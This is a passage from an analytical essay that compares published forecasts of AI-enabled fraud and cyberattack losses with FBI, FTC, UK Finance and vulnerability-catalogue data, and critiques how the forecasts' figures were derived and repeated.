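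The $40 billion figure appears to be the aggressive scenario, because Deloitte concludes that fraud could cost at most that much. The conservative scenario was about $22 billion, according to Biometric Update. The $18 billion difference is Deloitte's estimate of how much more fraud would cost with fast adoption than with slow adoption. It isn't an estimate of uplift, which would require a further scenario in which criminals don't use generative AI at all.

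The published growth rate doesn't quite fit the headline either. Deloitte gives 32% a year, but

$12.3 billion × 1.32⁴ = $37.3 billion

and reaching $40 billion would take 34% a year. Deloitte may simply have rounded the total up.

Deloitte's starting figure is easier to reconstruct. The 2023 losses that the FBI lists for 26 crime types add up to $12.35 billion, so Deloitte started from almost all reported internet crime, including ransomware, threats of violence and crimes against children.

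### The score after two years

Deloitte's forecast is for 2027, but its growth rate of 32% a year implies losses of $21.4 billion in 2025. The FBI recorded $20.877 billion that year, so the implied figure was 1.03 times the recorded losses. Adding up only the losses listed for each crime type, as Deloitte seems to have done for 2023, gives $20.3 billion and a ratio of 1.06.

Neither total counts only American fraud. People outside the United States reported almost $1.6 billion of the losses, and Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) puts the losses that the FBI classes as cyber-enabled fraud at $17.7 billion. Deloitte's starting figure was not limited to American fraud either, so the comparison is still fair.

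The score changes completely if the forecast was about AI-enabled fraud and not about fraud in general.

| What Deloitte may have meant | Implied for 2025 | Recorded in 2025 | Forecast ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses reported to IC3 | $21.4 billion | $20.9 billion | 1.03 |
| AI-enabled losses | $21.4 billion | $0.89 billion in complaints that mention AI | 24 |
| Losses that AI added after 2023 | $9.1 billion | Not measured | – |

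Even on the first reading, $40 billion now looks too high, because losses would have to grow by 38% a year in 2026 and 2027 to reach it. If they keep growing by 26%, as in 2025, they will come to about $33 billion. The conservative scenario looks much too low, because losses would pass $22 billion even if they grew by only 3% a year.

### What a trend line would have predicted

Losses reported to IC3 grew by about 44% a year from 2020 to 2023 and by about 29% a year from 2023 to 2025. A forecast made in 2024 by extrapolating past growth would have depended on how many years of data the forecaster used.

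| Basis of the forecast | Growth per year | 2025 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend from 2020 to 2023 | 44% | $25.9 billion | $53.5 billion |
| Trend from 2015 to 2023 | 35% | $23.0 billion | $42.1 billion |
| Trend from 2022 to 2023 | 21% | $18.4 billion | $27.1 billion |
| Deloitte's published rate | 32% | $21.4 billion | $37.3 billion |
| Recorded by the FBI | – | $20.9 billion | – |

Deloitte deserves some credit because its figure for 2025 was more accurate than any of the three trend lines. But extending the trend line from 2015 gives $42 billion for 2027 without any assumptions about generative AI. A nearly correct total is therefore no evidence that AI had the effect Deloitte expected.

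Deloitte's forecast was only loosely tied to AI. Its conservative scenario assumes that criminals are adopting generative AI, but it implies that losses grow 16% a year, more slowly than in any year from 2021 to 2023. Deloitte therefore can't have simply added an AI effect to the existing trend.

The slower growth in losses after 2023 does not show that AI made fraud less profitable. The earlier period began during the pandemic, and losses that triple in three years seldom keep growing that fast.

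The breakdown by type of crime is more informative than the total. The last two columns of the table below give the losses in 2025 complaints that mention AI and their share of all losses from each type of crime.

| Crime type | 2023 | 2025 | Change | AI-related, 2025 | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $4.57 billion | $8.65 billion | +89% | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $2.95 billion | $3.05 billion | +3% | $30 million | 1.0% |
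| Tech support fraud | $0.92 billion | $2.13 billion | +131% | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $0.65 billion | $0.93 billion | +42% | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $0.39 billion | $0.80 billion | +103% | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Employment fraud | $0.07 billion | $0.36 billion | +417% | $13 million | 3.5% |
| All losses | $12.5 billion | $20.9 billion | +67% | $893 million | 4.3% |

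Investment fraud accounted for about half of the increase. Most investment fraud now involves cryptocurrency. Scammers build trust over weeks or months, show the victim invented profits on a fake trading site and then demand "taxes" when the victim tries to withdraw. The FBI attributes these scams largely to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to do the work. Chatbots could clearly help with such conversations, but the business also grew by using forced labour.

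Tech support fraud and government impersonation both more than doubled, but complaints that mention AI accounted for less than 1% of the losses. Either victims of these crimes very rarely notice AI, or the crimes grew for other reasons.

### The forecast for email fraud

Deloitte singled out business email compromise as a crime that generative AI would worsen, because criminals could target many more victims with the same effort. It estimated that "generative AI email fraud losses" could reach about $11.5 billion by 2027 in its aggressive scenario. The estimate started from the $2.7 billion that the FBI recorded for all business email compromise in 2022.

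This part of the forecast has been much too high so far. For losses to grow from $2.7 billion in 2022 to $11.5 billion in 2027, they would have to rise 34% a year, reaching $6.4 billion in 2025. Victims reported $3.05 billion that year, less than half that amount. Losses fell in 2024 and have risen by only about 4% a year since 2022. They would now have to almost double in both 2026 and 2027 to reach $11.5 billion. Including the category "phishing/spoofing", which also covers fraudulent emails, would add only $216 million to the 2025 figure.

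That comparison favors Deloitte because it counts email fraud of every kind. If the $11.5 billion refers only to fraud in which criminals used AI, the comparable 2025 figure is $30 million in AI-related losses from business email compromise, reported in 135 complaints. The forecast for 2027 is 380 times that amount. The 2025 total is slightly more than the loss from the single call in Hong Kong.

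The Hong Kong case is still a good example of how AI could add to harm. Criminals had impersonated executives by email for years, but staging a live meeting with several familiar faces would have been extremely hard without deepfakes. The fraudsters took roughly 200 times the average loss from business email compromise in 2025, which was about $123,000. Deloitte wrongly expected that such crimes would soon be common enough to noticeably raise total losses.

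AI may have added to losses even though they hardly grew. Criminals may already use AI to write most of these emails, and banks and companies may have improved their checks quickly enough to cancel out the advantage. Deloitte would still have been wrong in that case, because it forecast the size of the losses.

### What the $893 million measures

The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, about 2% of all complaints. They accounted for $893 million in losses, which SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) describes as a minimum. Their share of all losses was higher, at 4.3%, because their average loss was about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average.

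Criminals probably used AI in more cases than that. A victim cannot tell that a chatbot wrote a fluent email, and someone who spends months corresponding with a supposed investment adviser may never learn that software wrote half of the messages. Victims are more likely to recognise a cloned voice or a deepfaked celebrity, so the label probably captures conspicuous uses of AI better than routine ones.

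But the figure isn't a strict lower bound, because the label also covers sham "AI trading" schemes whose operators used no AI. This matters most for investment fraud, which accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. The FBI doesn't say how many of the 4,356 investment complaints involved such schemes.

The FBI cites the gap between $632 million in AI-related investment losses and more than $8 billion in total investment fraud losses as evidence that many victims overlook AI. Many probably do, but the gap would be just as wide if most investment scammers didn't need AI.

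The FBI's counts are rough. Its breakdown of AI-related complaints by type of crime covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints and $799 million of the $893 million in losses, and the agency doesn't explain the difference. It gives the losses in complaints that mention both AI and cryptocurrency as $659 million in one place and $742 million in another. These gaps are too small to make the email forecast correct. Even if all of the $95 million missing from the breakdown came from business email compromise, AI-related complaints would account for only 4% of losses from that crime.

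Even a perfect count of AI use would not show how much of the loss AI caused, because complaints don't show what scammers could have stolen without it. Suppose scammers actually used AI to steal a quarter of the $20.9 billion, or about $5.2 billion. If they could have stolen nine-tenths of that money with messages they wrote themselves, AI added about $520 million. If they could have stolen only half, AI added $2.6 billion.

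The direction of the error is also uncertain. AI might save a gang time that it uses to run more scams, including some without AI, which a count of AI-enabled crimes would miss. Voice cloning shows that publicity can be a misleading guide to losses. In 2025, victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, sometimes with a cloned voice.

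### How the $40 billion changed as others repeated it

Deloitte forecast fraud losses in the United States, but it wrote for banks, and its conclusion refers to the cost to "banks and their customers". Other publications soon mentioned only the banks. Quartz described the $40 billion as "U.S. banking losses from fraud", and Tech Brew ran the headline *Banks could lose billions to AI scammers, Deloitte predicts* (2024).

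The FBI's data can't support this version, because its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) records what victims lost, not who ultimately bore the loss. More than half of the 2025 total, $11.4 billion, involved cryptocurrency. Deloitte explains in a later article that American banks have no general legal duty to refund customers who are tricked into sending money themselves. Most of the $40 billion would therefore fall on the victims.

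Like DuckDuckGoose, at least two other publications presented losses from fraud in general as losses from AI-enabled fraud. CryptoPolitan's *Deloitte projects $40 billion losses in AI-led fraud by 2027* compares losses "due to generative-AI-enabled fraud" in 2027 with "the $12.3 billion recorded in 2023". Fortunly's *AI Fraud Prevention Statistics for 2026* also treats the $12.3 billion as losses from AI. If that were correct, criminals would have used generative AI in practically every internet crime reported to the FBI in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release.

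Deloitte also contributed to this confusion in September 2024, when it wrote that generative AI "could drive" the increase from about $12 billion to $40 billion (Deloitte, 2024). "Drive" suggests that AI would cause most or all of the $28 billion rise, whereas "enable" leaves room for other causes. Deloitte had published no calculation of AI's share of the increase.

Another Biometric Update article referred to "up to $40 billion at risk, caused by generative AI-powered fraud". The sentence doesn't include a country or year, so a reader could easily think the figure is worldwide. It does keep "up to", which many other versions omit.

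AI CERTs made Deloitte's forecast sound more rigorous than it was by reporting that the scenarios came from Monte Carlo simulations. These run a model thousands of times with randomly varied inputs to estimate how likely each result is, so readers might reasonably suppose that Deloitte had estimated a probability for its $40 billion figure. Deloitte's account of its method mentions no simulations, only scores and growth rates that its staff assigned.

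### Deloitte's second forecast

Deloitte later made a narrower forecast about authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim is deceived into making the payment. It estimated that Americans lost $8.3 billion this way in 2024, and forecast that losses would reach $14.9 billion by 2028 in its baseline scenario, or $18.2 billion in an aggressive scenario where AI-driven fraud outpaces defences.

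This time Deloitte used data from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects reports of all kinds of consumer fraud, including scams that don't start online. Deloitte chose the 20 of the FTC's 48 fraud categories that it considered most exposed to push payment fraud and estimated what share of their losses came from it. In the forecasts, losses grow 16% a year in the baseline scenario and 22% in the aggressive one. Both rates are well below the 32% in the earlier forecast, though that forecast covered different crimes.

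Judging by 2025 data, the second forecast may be too low. It implies losses that year of $9.6 billion in the baseline scenario and $10.1 billion in the aggressive one. The FTC doesn't publish a total for Deloitte's 20 categories, but it reports that losses to all types of fraud rose by about 25% to roughly $16 billion. If push payment fraud losses grew at the same rate, they reached $10.4 billion, above both scenarios.

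Investment scams alone could have caused this. Reported losses from them rose from $5.7 billion in 2024 to $7.9 billion in 2025. Deloitte counted $4.6 billion of the 2024 losses as push payment fraud. If that portion grew at the same rate, it rose by $1.8 billion, more than the baseline scenario's $1.3 billion increase for all 20 categories combined.

The aggressive AI scenario assumes both more AI-driven fraud and defences that fail to keep up, but losses could also exceed its forecast for another reason. If losses stay on their current course, people will probably say the scenario came true, whatever the cause. The FTC's two announcements of the 2025 figures don't mention AI. The Daily Hodl (2026) quotes the agency's testimony that reported losses have risen by nearly 430% since 2020, largely because many more people report losing $100,000 or more. That is about 40% a year, so growth in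 2025 was slower than average by this measure too.

Some of the same losses probably appear in both the FTC and FBI data, so the FTC's 25% and the FBI's 26% do not independently confirm each other. AARP's *New FBI Report* points out that the two data sets overlap, and the FTC also takes in reports from other government agencies.

The FTC also tries to correct for victims who never report. Its estimate of what American consumers lost to fraud in 2024 runs as high as $195.9 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. By that measure, fraud losses may have passed $40 billion before Deloitte's forecast had run for a year. The best reason to judge the forecast's outcome by IC3 data is that Deloitte used IC3 data for its starting figure.

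### Fraud in Britain

Britain is a useful comparison because criminals there can use the same AI tools on victims who also speak English. The British data are also better in one respect, because UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) compiles confirmed losses from banks and other payment companies. It can therefore include losses that victims reported to their bank but not to the police.

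British losses have grown far more slowly than American ones. Payment fraud of all kinds rose by 10%, from £1.17 billion in 2023 to £1.28 billion in 2025, while losses reported to IC3 rose by 67%. Push payment fraud, the part that depends on deceiving people, rose by 25% over the same two years, but in 2025 it was still slightly below its level in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release.

| Type of push payment fraud | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
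|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | £171.7 million | £107.8 million | £221.5 million |
| Purchase scams | £64.1 million | £85.9 million | £118.1 million |
| Impersonation of police or bank staff | £137.3 million | £78.9 million | £55.5 million |
| Invoice and mandate scams | £56.7 million | £50.3 million | £41.3 million |
| CEO fraud | £12.7 million | £11.6 million | £5.6 million |
| All types | £583.2 million | £459.7 million | £576.4 million |

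Losses fell in impersonation fraud, where cloned voices and faces should help criminals most. CEO fraud, in which a criminal poses as a senior manager to obtain an urgent payment, is the closest British category to the Hong Kong case. Losses from it fell by 53% in 2025, to £5.6 million in 197 cases. The total is volatile because there are so few cases, and one theft the size of the Hong Kong one would have been more than three times the year's losses. But losses from impersonation of police and bank staff, which involves thousands of cases, have fallen every year since 2021.

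UK Finance credits this decline to public awareness campaigns and to warnings that customers see when making a payment. Banks can also check whether the name on an account matches the intended recipient, which helps when a criminal tries to divert a genuine payment. This check does little against an investment scam, because the victim intends to pay the scammer. AI may therefore have made impersonation more convincing while the banks' checks made it less profitable.

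Investment scams are the strongest candidate for an AI effect, since losses from them roughly doubled in both countries between 2023 and 2025. UK Finance attributes these scams to fraudulent advertisements and social media posts that promise large returns, and scammers can make both with AI. However, the timing of the scams is uncertain. UK Finance records a loss when the bank confirms the fraud, and victims sometimes take years to realise what has happened, so some of the 2025 losses come from scams that began much earlier.

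None of the British figures measures the use of AI. UK Finance records where scams began, and found that 66% of push payment cases started online and 17% by phone or text. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* says that the online share reflects scammers' use of AI, but people were losing money to fake sellers on the internet long before generative AI. The claim about AI in UK Finance's (2026) press release for the report comes from an adviser at Nasdaq Verafin, a partner in the report. The company sells financial-crime technology, so it benefits from concern about fraud.

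BioCatch, the report's other partner, recorded a 62% rise in attempted scams at nine British institutions in 2025, compared with the 19% rise in push payment losses. Cheaper AI tools could explain a large increase in attempts that mostly fail. A forecaster who assumed that losses would rise as fast as attempts would have predicted more than three times the actual increase.

Losses have kept rising in 2026. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that push payment fraud cost £316 million in the first half of the year, 22% more than a year earlier, while unauthorised fraud fell by 2%. If the second half is similar, push payment losses will pass the 2021 record. Their growth would then match the rate in Deloitte's aggressive scenario for the United States, but there is again no data on how much AI contributed.

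Changes in policy make the British trend harder to interpret. Since October 2024 payment companies have had to reimburse most victims of push payment fraud, which gives them a stronger reason to stop it. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), an independent evaluation published by the Payment Systems Regulator found that the regulator's policies had reduced fraud losses in their first year. UK Finance says that reimbursement "is not stopping the fraud", and its figures show losses rising. Both could be right, because losses can rise and still be lower than they would have been without the policy. The rules also exclude payments abroad, which UK Finance counts and which grew by 40% in 2025.

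Later revisions to fraud figures can change the direction of a trend. UK Finance first reported total losses of £1.17 billion for 2024, the same as in 2023, and a 20% fall in push payment cases, according to Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*. The 2026 edition of UK Finance's figures puts 2024 losses at £1.23 billion, a rise of 5%, and shows almost no change in the number of push payment cases from 2023. This revision would change the assessment of a forecast of rising fraud losses from wrong to right.

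## 2024 to 2026: Forecasts of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Forecasts of AI-enabled cyberattacks are harder to check than forecasts of fraud. Fraud victims usually know how much they lost, but an organisation that suffers a break-in often can't tell how the intruder got in, let alone whether AI helped. The British government's cautious forecasts have mostly held up, though they largely described changes already under way. Nobody can score Gartner's prediction that 17% of attacks would involve generative AI, and MIT took down a paper that attributed 80% of ransomware attacks to AI. In 2026, by contrast, the number of published software flaws far exceeded a careful forecast, mostly because people were using AI to find them.

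Some of these forecasts are about capability (what attackers could do with AI), while others are about activity (what attackers actually do) or damage (what victims lose). Evidence about one often can't show whether a forecast about another was right.

### Britain's forecasts to 2025

In January 2024 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its forecasts for the next two years in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. The report gave no percentages, but British intelligence analysts use a fixed set of probability terms. The government's guidance, *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), gives the probability range for each term, so outsiders can convert the forecasts into numbers.

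| Judgement | Term used | Official range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI increases the volume and impact of attacks by January 2026 | Almost certainly | 95% to just under 100% | Probably correct, but nobody has measured the increase |
| AI-written deception of victims increases by January 2026 | Highly likely | 80% to 90% | Correct |
| Only expert, well-resourced attackers make sophisticated use of AI to 2025 | Highly likely | 80% to 90% | Probably correct |
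| AI contributes to the ransomware threat by January 2026 | Likely | 55% to 75% | Probably correct, but the contribution may be small |
| Attackers achieve more advanced uses of AI before 2025 | Unlikely | 25% to 35% | Apparently did not happen |
| Highly capable states have enough malware to train an AI model on it | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Impossible to judge from public evidence |

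The best independent evidence for these results is the 2025 threat report from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, as summarised by Gooding (2025) in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*. ENISA found that criminals were using AI to write phishing emails, clone voices and pick out valuable targets from collected data. It found that AI-using malware existed only as researchers' demonstrations. This fits the NCSC's view that AI would mainly help attackers deceive people and that more advanced uses would come later, although a public report could easily miss a secret state operation.

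The NCSC's most confident forecast is also the hardest to test. Almost any extra attack would make it true, and showing that AI caused the extra attacks requires estimating how many would have happened without AI. In a later announcement, *Risk facing UK widely underestimated*, the NCSC said that criminals were using AI to "increase the volume and heighten the impact of cyber attacks". This wording is nearly identical to the forecast's, but it is the NCSC's own assessment and doesn't include a count of attacks.

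The NCSC also wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of cyber operations "will indicate" that attackers had harnessed AI effectively. This is a poor test, because attacks can increase for many other reasons, such as more criminals or more devices to attack. Ransomware grew into a major threat well before ChatGPT, and under this test any further growth would count as evidence that attackers had harnessed AI effectively.

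A Brier score would overstate the NCSC's forecasting skill for a related reason. If "almost certainly" means 97% and the event happened, the score is 0.0009, which is close to perfect. But the NCSC also reported in January 2024 that attackers of every type were already using AI, so it was mostly predicting that a trend would continue. Its forecast that advanced uses were unlikely before 2025 was riskier. If "unlikely" means 30% and those uses did not occur by then, that forecast scores 0.09.

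Unlike most forecasters, the NCSC rated how much AI would help three groups of attackers at each of five stages of an attack. It expected less-skilled criminals and activists to get the most help with phishing, a "significant uplift (from low base)". It expected no group to get more than minimal help with moving through a network after breaking in. The ratings have no units, so "moderate uplift" could mean 5% or 50% more successful attacks, and doubling the ability of a very weak attacker may make little difference to victims. The ratings also describe capability, so even correct ones would not show how many more attacks would follow.

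### What Britain expects by 2027

The NCSC updated its forecasts in May 2025 with *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. None of the new deadlines has clearly passed, and "to 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year.

The NCSC considered it highly likely that the most important development would be the use of AI to find software flaws and work out how to exploit them. It also judged that AI would almost certainly shorten the time between a flaw's publication and its first use in an attack, and this forecast already looks good. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites figures from VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, in which the median time fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The NCSC had written that the time had already "shrunk to days", which may be true of the flaws attackers want most but not of the typical flaw in VulnCheck's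 data.

Researchers at Google suspect that AI is one cause of faster attacks, though there could be others (Greig, 2026, *Google*). They think attackers may find it easier to have AI compare the old and new versions of a program to learn what an update fixed than to discover unknown flaws. Anyone who has not installed the update is then exposed.

The NCSC also judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" by 2027, which means a probability of 25% to 35%. Whoever scores this forecast will have to decide how much human involvement it allows. If a person chooses the target and approves one step while AI does everything else, the attack is not fully automated and the NCSC would still be right, even though the victim might see no difference.

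### Gartner's 17%

Gartner (2024) predicted that by 2027, "17% of total cyberattacks/data leaks will involve generative AI". The prediction appears in a press release about spending on security products, which gives no method, data source or starting figure. Read literally, it forecasts the share of incidents that will involve generative AI, not how much uplift the technology will give attackers.

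AI's share of cyberattacks depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose a company receives 1,000 phishing emails in a year, half of them written with AI, and suffers ten break-ins, one of them involving AI. If every email counts as an attack, AI's share is about 50%, and Gartner's forecast would be far too low. If only break-ins count, the share is 10%, and the forecast would be too high.

Gartner also did not say whether "data leaks" included accidents, such as an employee pasting confidential files into a chatbot. These may cause leaks that involve generative AI, but they are not misuse because there is no attacker.

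Gartner's later survey, in which 62% of organisations reported a deepfake attack, can't show whether the forecast was right, because the survey counts organisations and the forecast is about a share of attacks. A company that suffered 999 ordinary attacks and one deepfake would count towards the 62%, though AI's share of its attacks was 0.1%. CRN's *Gartner survey flags sharp rise in genAI-driven cyberattacks* adds that 29% reported an attack on their own generative AI systems, but such attacks don't necessarily use AI.

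Complaints to the FBI are no better for resolving these forecasts, because a ransomware victim may see only locked files and a demand for payment, which don't show whether the attacker used AI. A usable source would be a fixed sample of break-ins that professional investigators examined in the same way every year, with a published rule for what counts as AI use. Even then, investigators would miss much of the AI use. For example, they can recover the email that deceived an employee, but they can seldom prove from the text who or what wrote it.

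### The paper that blamed AI for 80% of ransomware

In April 2025, two researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two employees of the company Safe Security published a far higher number. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware attacks (80.83%) to "AI-enabled Threat Actors". In the paper's summary, this became the claim that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks".

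The researchers labelled certain criminal groups as AI users and attributed every attack by those groups to AI, without examining each attack for signs of its use. If a gang member had once asked a chatbot to translate a message, this method could attribute all of the gang's attacks to AI.

The evidence for the labels was also weak. For four of the eight groups, which made up three-quarters of the supposedly AI-driven attacks, Siegel and colleagues cited advisories from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Gooding reports that none of those advisories mentions AI. For a fifth group, Akira, they cited a web page whose headline said experts were warning that the gang was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is a prediction about the following year rather than evidence about 2024. The strongest case was FunkSec, which the security company Check Point had described as powered by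 AI. FunkSec accounted for 74 attacks, or 2.6% of the total.

The percentage has a further fault that would remain even if every label were right. The eight groups' attacks add up to 2,272. A later table in the paper lists the "top 10" ransomware groups associated with AI, which are the same eight and two more, Play and Medusa. The 2024 attacks of all ten add up to:

2,272 + 340 + 199 = 2,811

This equals the total the paper gives for all recorded ransomware attacks. The 80.83% is therefore eight groups' share of the attacks by ten groups, and the calculation leaves out attacks by every other gang. Siegel and colleagues associate all ten groups with AI, so by their own labels the share would be 100%.

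The paper drew little criticism at first. In September 2025, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and rested on "comprehensive, real-world data". In late October, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". He said that he monitored many of the gangs and that the claims about them were untrue, and he pointed out that some had been operating before the boom in generative AI. Siegel and colleagues even gave WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

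MIT then replaced the paper with a notice that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). No revised version appears to have followed. Siegel said the main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that someone should find a way to measure it. Both points are reasonable, but the call for a way to measure AI use is hard to reconcile with the paper having reported the share to two decimal places.

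Safe Security sells an AI-based system for measuring cyber risk, and the paper urged companies to adopt AI for managing that risk, so two of the four authors had a commercial interest in the conclusion. But the published method is better evidence against the number than that interest is, as with the trillion-dollar estimates of cybercrime.

### What investigators found instead

People who investigate break-ins describe ransomware very differently. In Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, 44% of confirmed breaches involved ransomware, and attackers mostly got in with stolen passwords or through software flaws. Gooding found nothing in the report showing that AI ran or sped up ransomware attacks. Mandiant and Sophos, which respond to attacks, also point to stolen credentials and weak login checks. Beaumont wrote that he had never seen an "AI ransomware" incident, and other investigators agreed.

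This is good evidence against the claim that AI drives whole attacks, because investigators would probably have noticed software making decisions inside a victim's network. It is much weaker evidence about AI use in general. For example, an AI-written email may have tricked an employee into giving away a password, but a criminal who later buys that password leaves no sign of how the seller got it. The share of ransomware attacks in which someone used AI at some step is unknown, and it could be large even if AI's uplift is small.

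Surveys of security leaders don't fill this gap. In one sponsored by the security company CrowdStrike, 38% of 1,100 respondents named AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. This result shows only what respondents worry about, and some of them may have formed their opinion from claims such as the 80% figure.

### A forecast that was too low

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of people who respond to cyberattacks, forecasts how many software flaws will enter the public catalogue each year. Each flaw gets an identifier called a CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Anyone can check FIRST's forecast against a public count, which Gartner's forecast lacks.

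FIRST predicted 41,000 to 50,000 new vulnerabilities for 2025 (BetaNews, *Record-breaking number of vulnerabilities predicted for 2025*, 2025). The total was 49,972, which was 28 below the top of the range, according to Computer Weekly. FIRST counted the forecast as a success but changed its method because a total so close to the upper limit suggested that the range was too low.

The new statistical model used past records from the catalogue and allowed for a lasting change in publication patterns in 2017 and 2018. Its interval could extend further above the median than below it, because FIRST thought a large surprise was more likely to be upward. DRJ's *FIRST Releases 2026 Vulnerability Report, Projecting Record-Breaking Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (2026) gives the forecast FIRST published in February, a median of 59,427 CVEs for 2026 with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673.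 FIRST added that 70,000 to 100,000 was "entirely possible".

Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* on 18 November that the year's total had passed 100,000. Six weeks of the year remained, so the median forecast was at most 0.59 times the final total. A simple trend line would have done about as badly. Published flaws grew by roughly 27% a year from 2020 to 2025, and another year at that rate would have brought the annual total to about 61,000.

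The interval may fail as well, because at the recent pace the year would end at about 120,000 CVEs, slightly above FIRST's upper limit. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) put the total at 20,293 at the end of April. Google's count for August was 10,740, its highest monthly figure up to then, so May to August can have added at most about 43,000. By 14 November the total on the counting site CVE.ICU, which runs slightly behind some other counts, was 97,664. At least 34,400 CVEs were therefore added in the 74 days after August, or 465 a day. One miss would not discredit a 90% interval, and FIRST's wide range was far more useful here than its median.

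### Why the forecast failed

AI did not cause the early growth. Gamblin, who works on FIRST's forecasts, traced most of it to two organisations that had expanded their cataloguing. GitHub, which hosts software projects, published 4,313 flaws from January to April, up from 785 a year earlier, largely by giving identifiers to flaws it had already listed elsewhere. VulnCheck's count rose from 26 to 837. Flaws discovered by AI made up less than 1% of the total.

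At that point the forecast was still fairly accurate. A third of the 59,427 median is 19,809, and the actual count for the first third of the year was 2% higher. Gamblin reported that the count was 46% above the forecast, but measured this against a series of monthly forecasts that adds up to only 43,757 for the year. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) repeated the 46% figure alongside a revised forecast of about 66,000, which is about 11% above the original median.

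That revision soon failed too. Gamblin's model, retrained on data through April, projected 5,499 new flaws for August, but Google counted almost twice as many. Gamblin had written that AI-assisted searches would probably become important in the second half of the year, but the model could only extend the recent pattern of publication and had no input for how much better an AI system was about to become at finding flaws.

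The change is clearest at Microsoft. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, cites Cisco's research unit Talos, which found that Microsoft's monthly security releases covered about 100 flaws on average before June, 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Software quality could not have fallen enough in a few months to explain this increase, so people must have found flaws that were already there. According to Cornelißen, VulnCheck attributes most of the overall surge to AI.

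This is a judgement rather than a count, because the catalogue doesn't reliably record which flaws people found with AI. VulnCheck could credit only 442 of the year's flaws to Anthropic by 9 November, about 0.5% of the total, so most of the AI-assisted discoveries must have come from many other researchers and companies. People would eventually have made some of these discoveries without AI. Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the stock of old code. If so, forecasters who extend the 2026 growth rate into 2027 could make the opposite mistake and predict far too many flaws.

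### How many flaws attackers used

Attackers never use most published flaws. VulnCheck found that the share with known exploitation stayed near 1.4% in 2026, which sounds reassuring. But a constant share of a doubled total is a doubled number:

0.014 × 48,150 ≈ 670 in 2025

0.014 × 97,664 ≈ 1,370 by mid-November 2026

VulnCheck's own count for 2026 was 1,363. If the share was the same in both years, defenders had about 700 more exploited flaws to deal with than a year earlier. Other counts of exploited flaws grew more slowly.

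| Who counted | Exploited flaws | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 1,363 by mid-November 2026 | About double 2025, at a constant 1.4% |
| Google | 141 in January to August 2026, 127 in all of 2025 | About 67% at a yearly rate |
| CISA | Additions to its list of flaws confirmed in attacks | 37% over a year |

The number of published flaws rose by 105% while additions to CISA's list rose by 37%, so by CISA's measure the share that attackers exploited fell by about a third. VulnCheck's count is nearly ten times Google's, which suggests that the organisations require different levels of proof. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, puts the growth in Google's data at almost 100%, perhaps because she compares the same months of each year. The number of exploited flaws rose in all three counts.

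Some of the flaws published in the autumn will be added to these lists later. The median delay is 80 days, so attackers had not yet had time to use many of them. Microsoft's October release is limited evidence for the same reason, since attackers had exploited only one of its 1,415 flaws when the release came out.

The catalogue is mainly a record of what defenders have found, because most people who report a flaw so that the developer can fix it are defenders, and attackers keep their own discoveries secret. The 700 flaws found by AI should therefore not be counted as 700 new ways in for attackers, and a higher total can mean that software is becoming safer. In July, Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI had so far helped people find flaws more than exploit them.

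Publishing a flaw can also help attackers by showing them where to look on systems that nobody has updated. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. The net effect on victims depends largely on whether they fix flaws before attackers learn to exploit them.

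### From capability to damage

Cyberattack capability is hard to measure, even from public evidence. Researchers and attackers often post sample code that shows how to exploit a flaw. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 such samples and write-ups by mid-August, already 87% of the number for all of 2025. But fake samples written by AI had become common for prominent flaws, and VulnCheck's most frequent reason for rejecting a posting was that it contained no exploit code. A forecaster who used the number of postings to measure capability would have overestimated its growth.

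More capability need not lead to more attacks, because a gang may already have more stolen passwords than it has time to use. More attacks need not lead to more damage either. The damage can be written as a product:

damage = attempts × success rate × average loss per success

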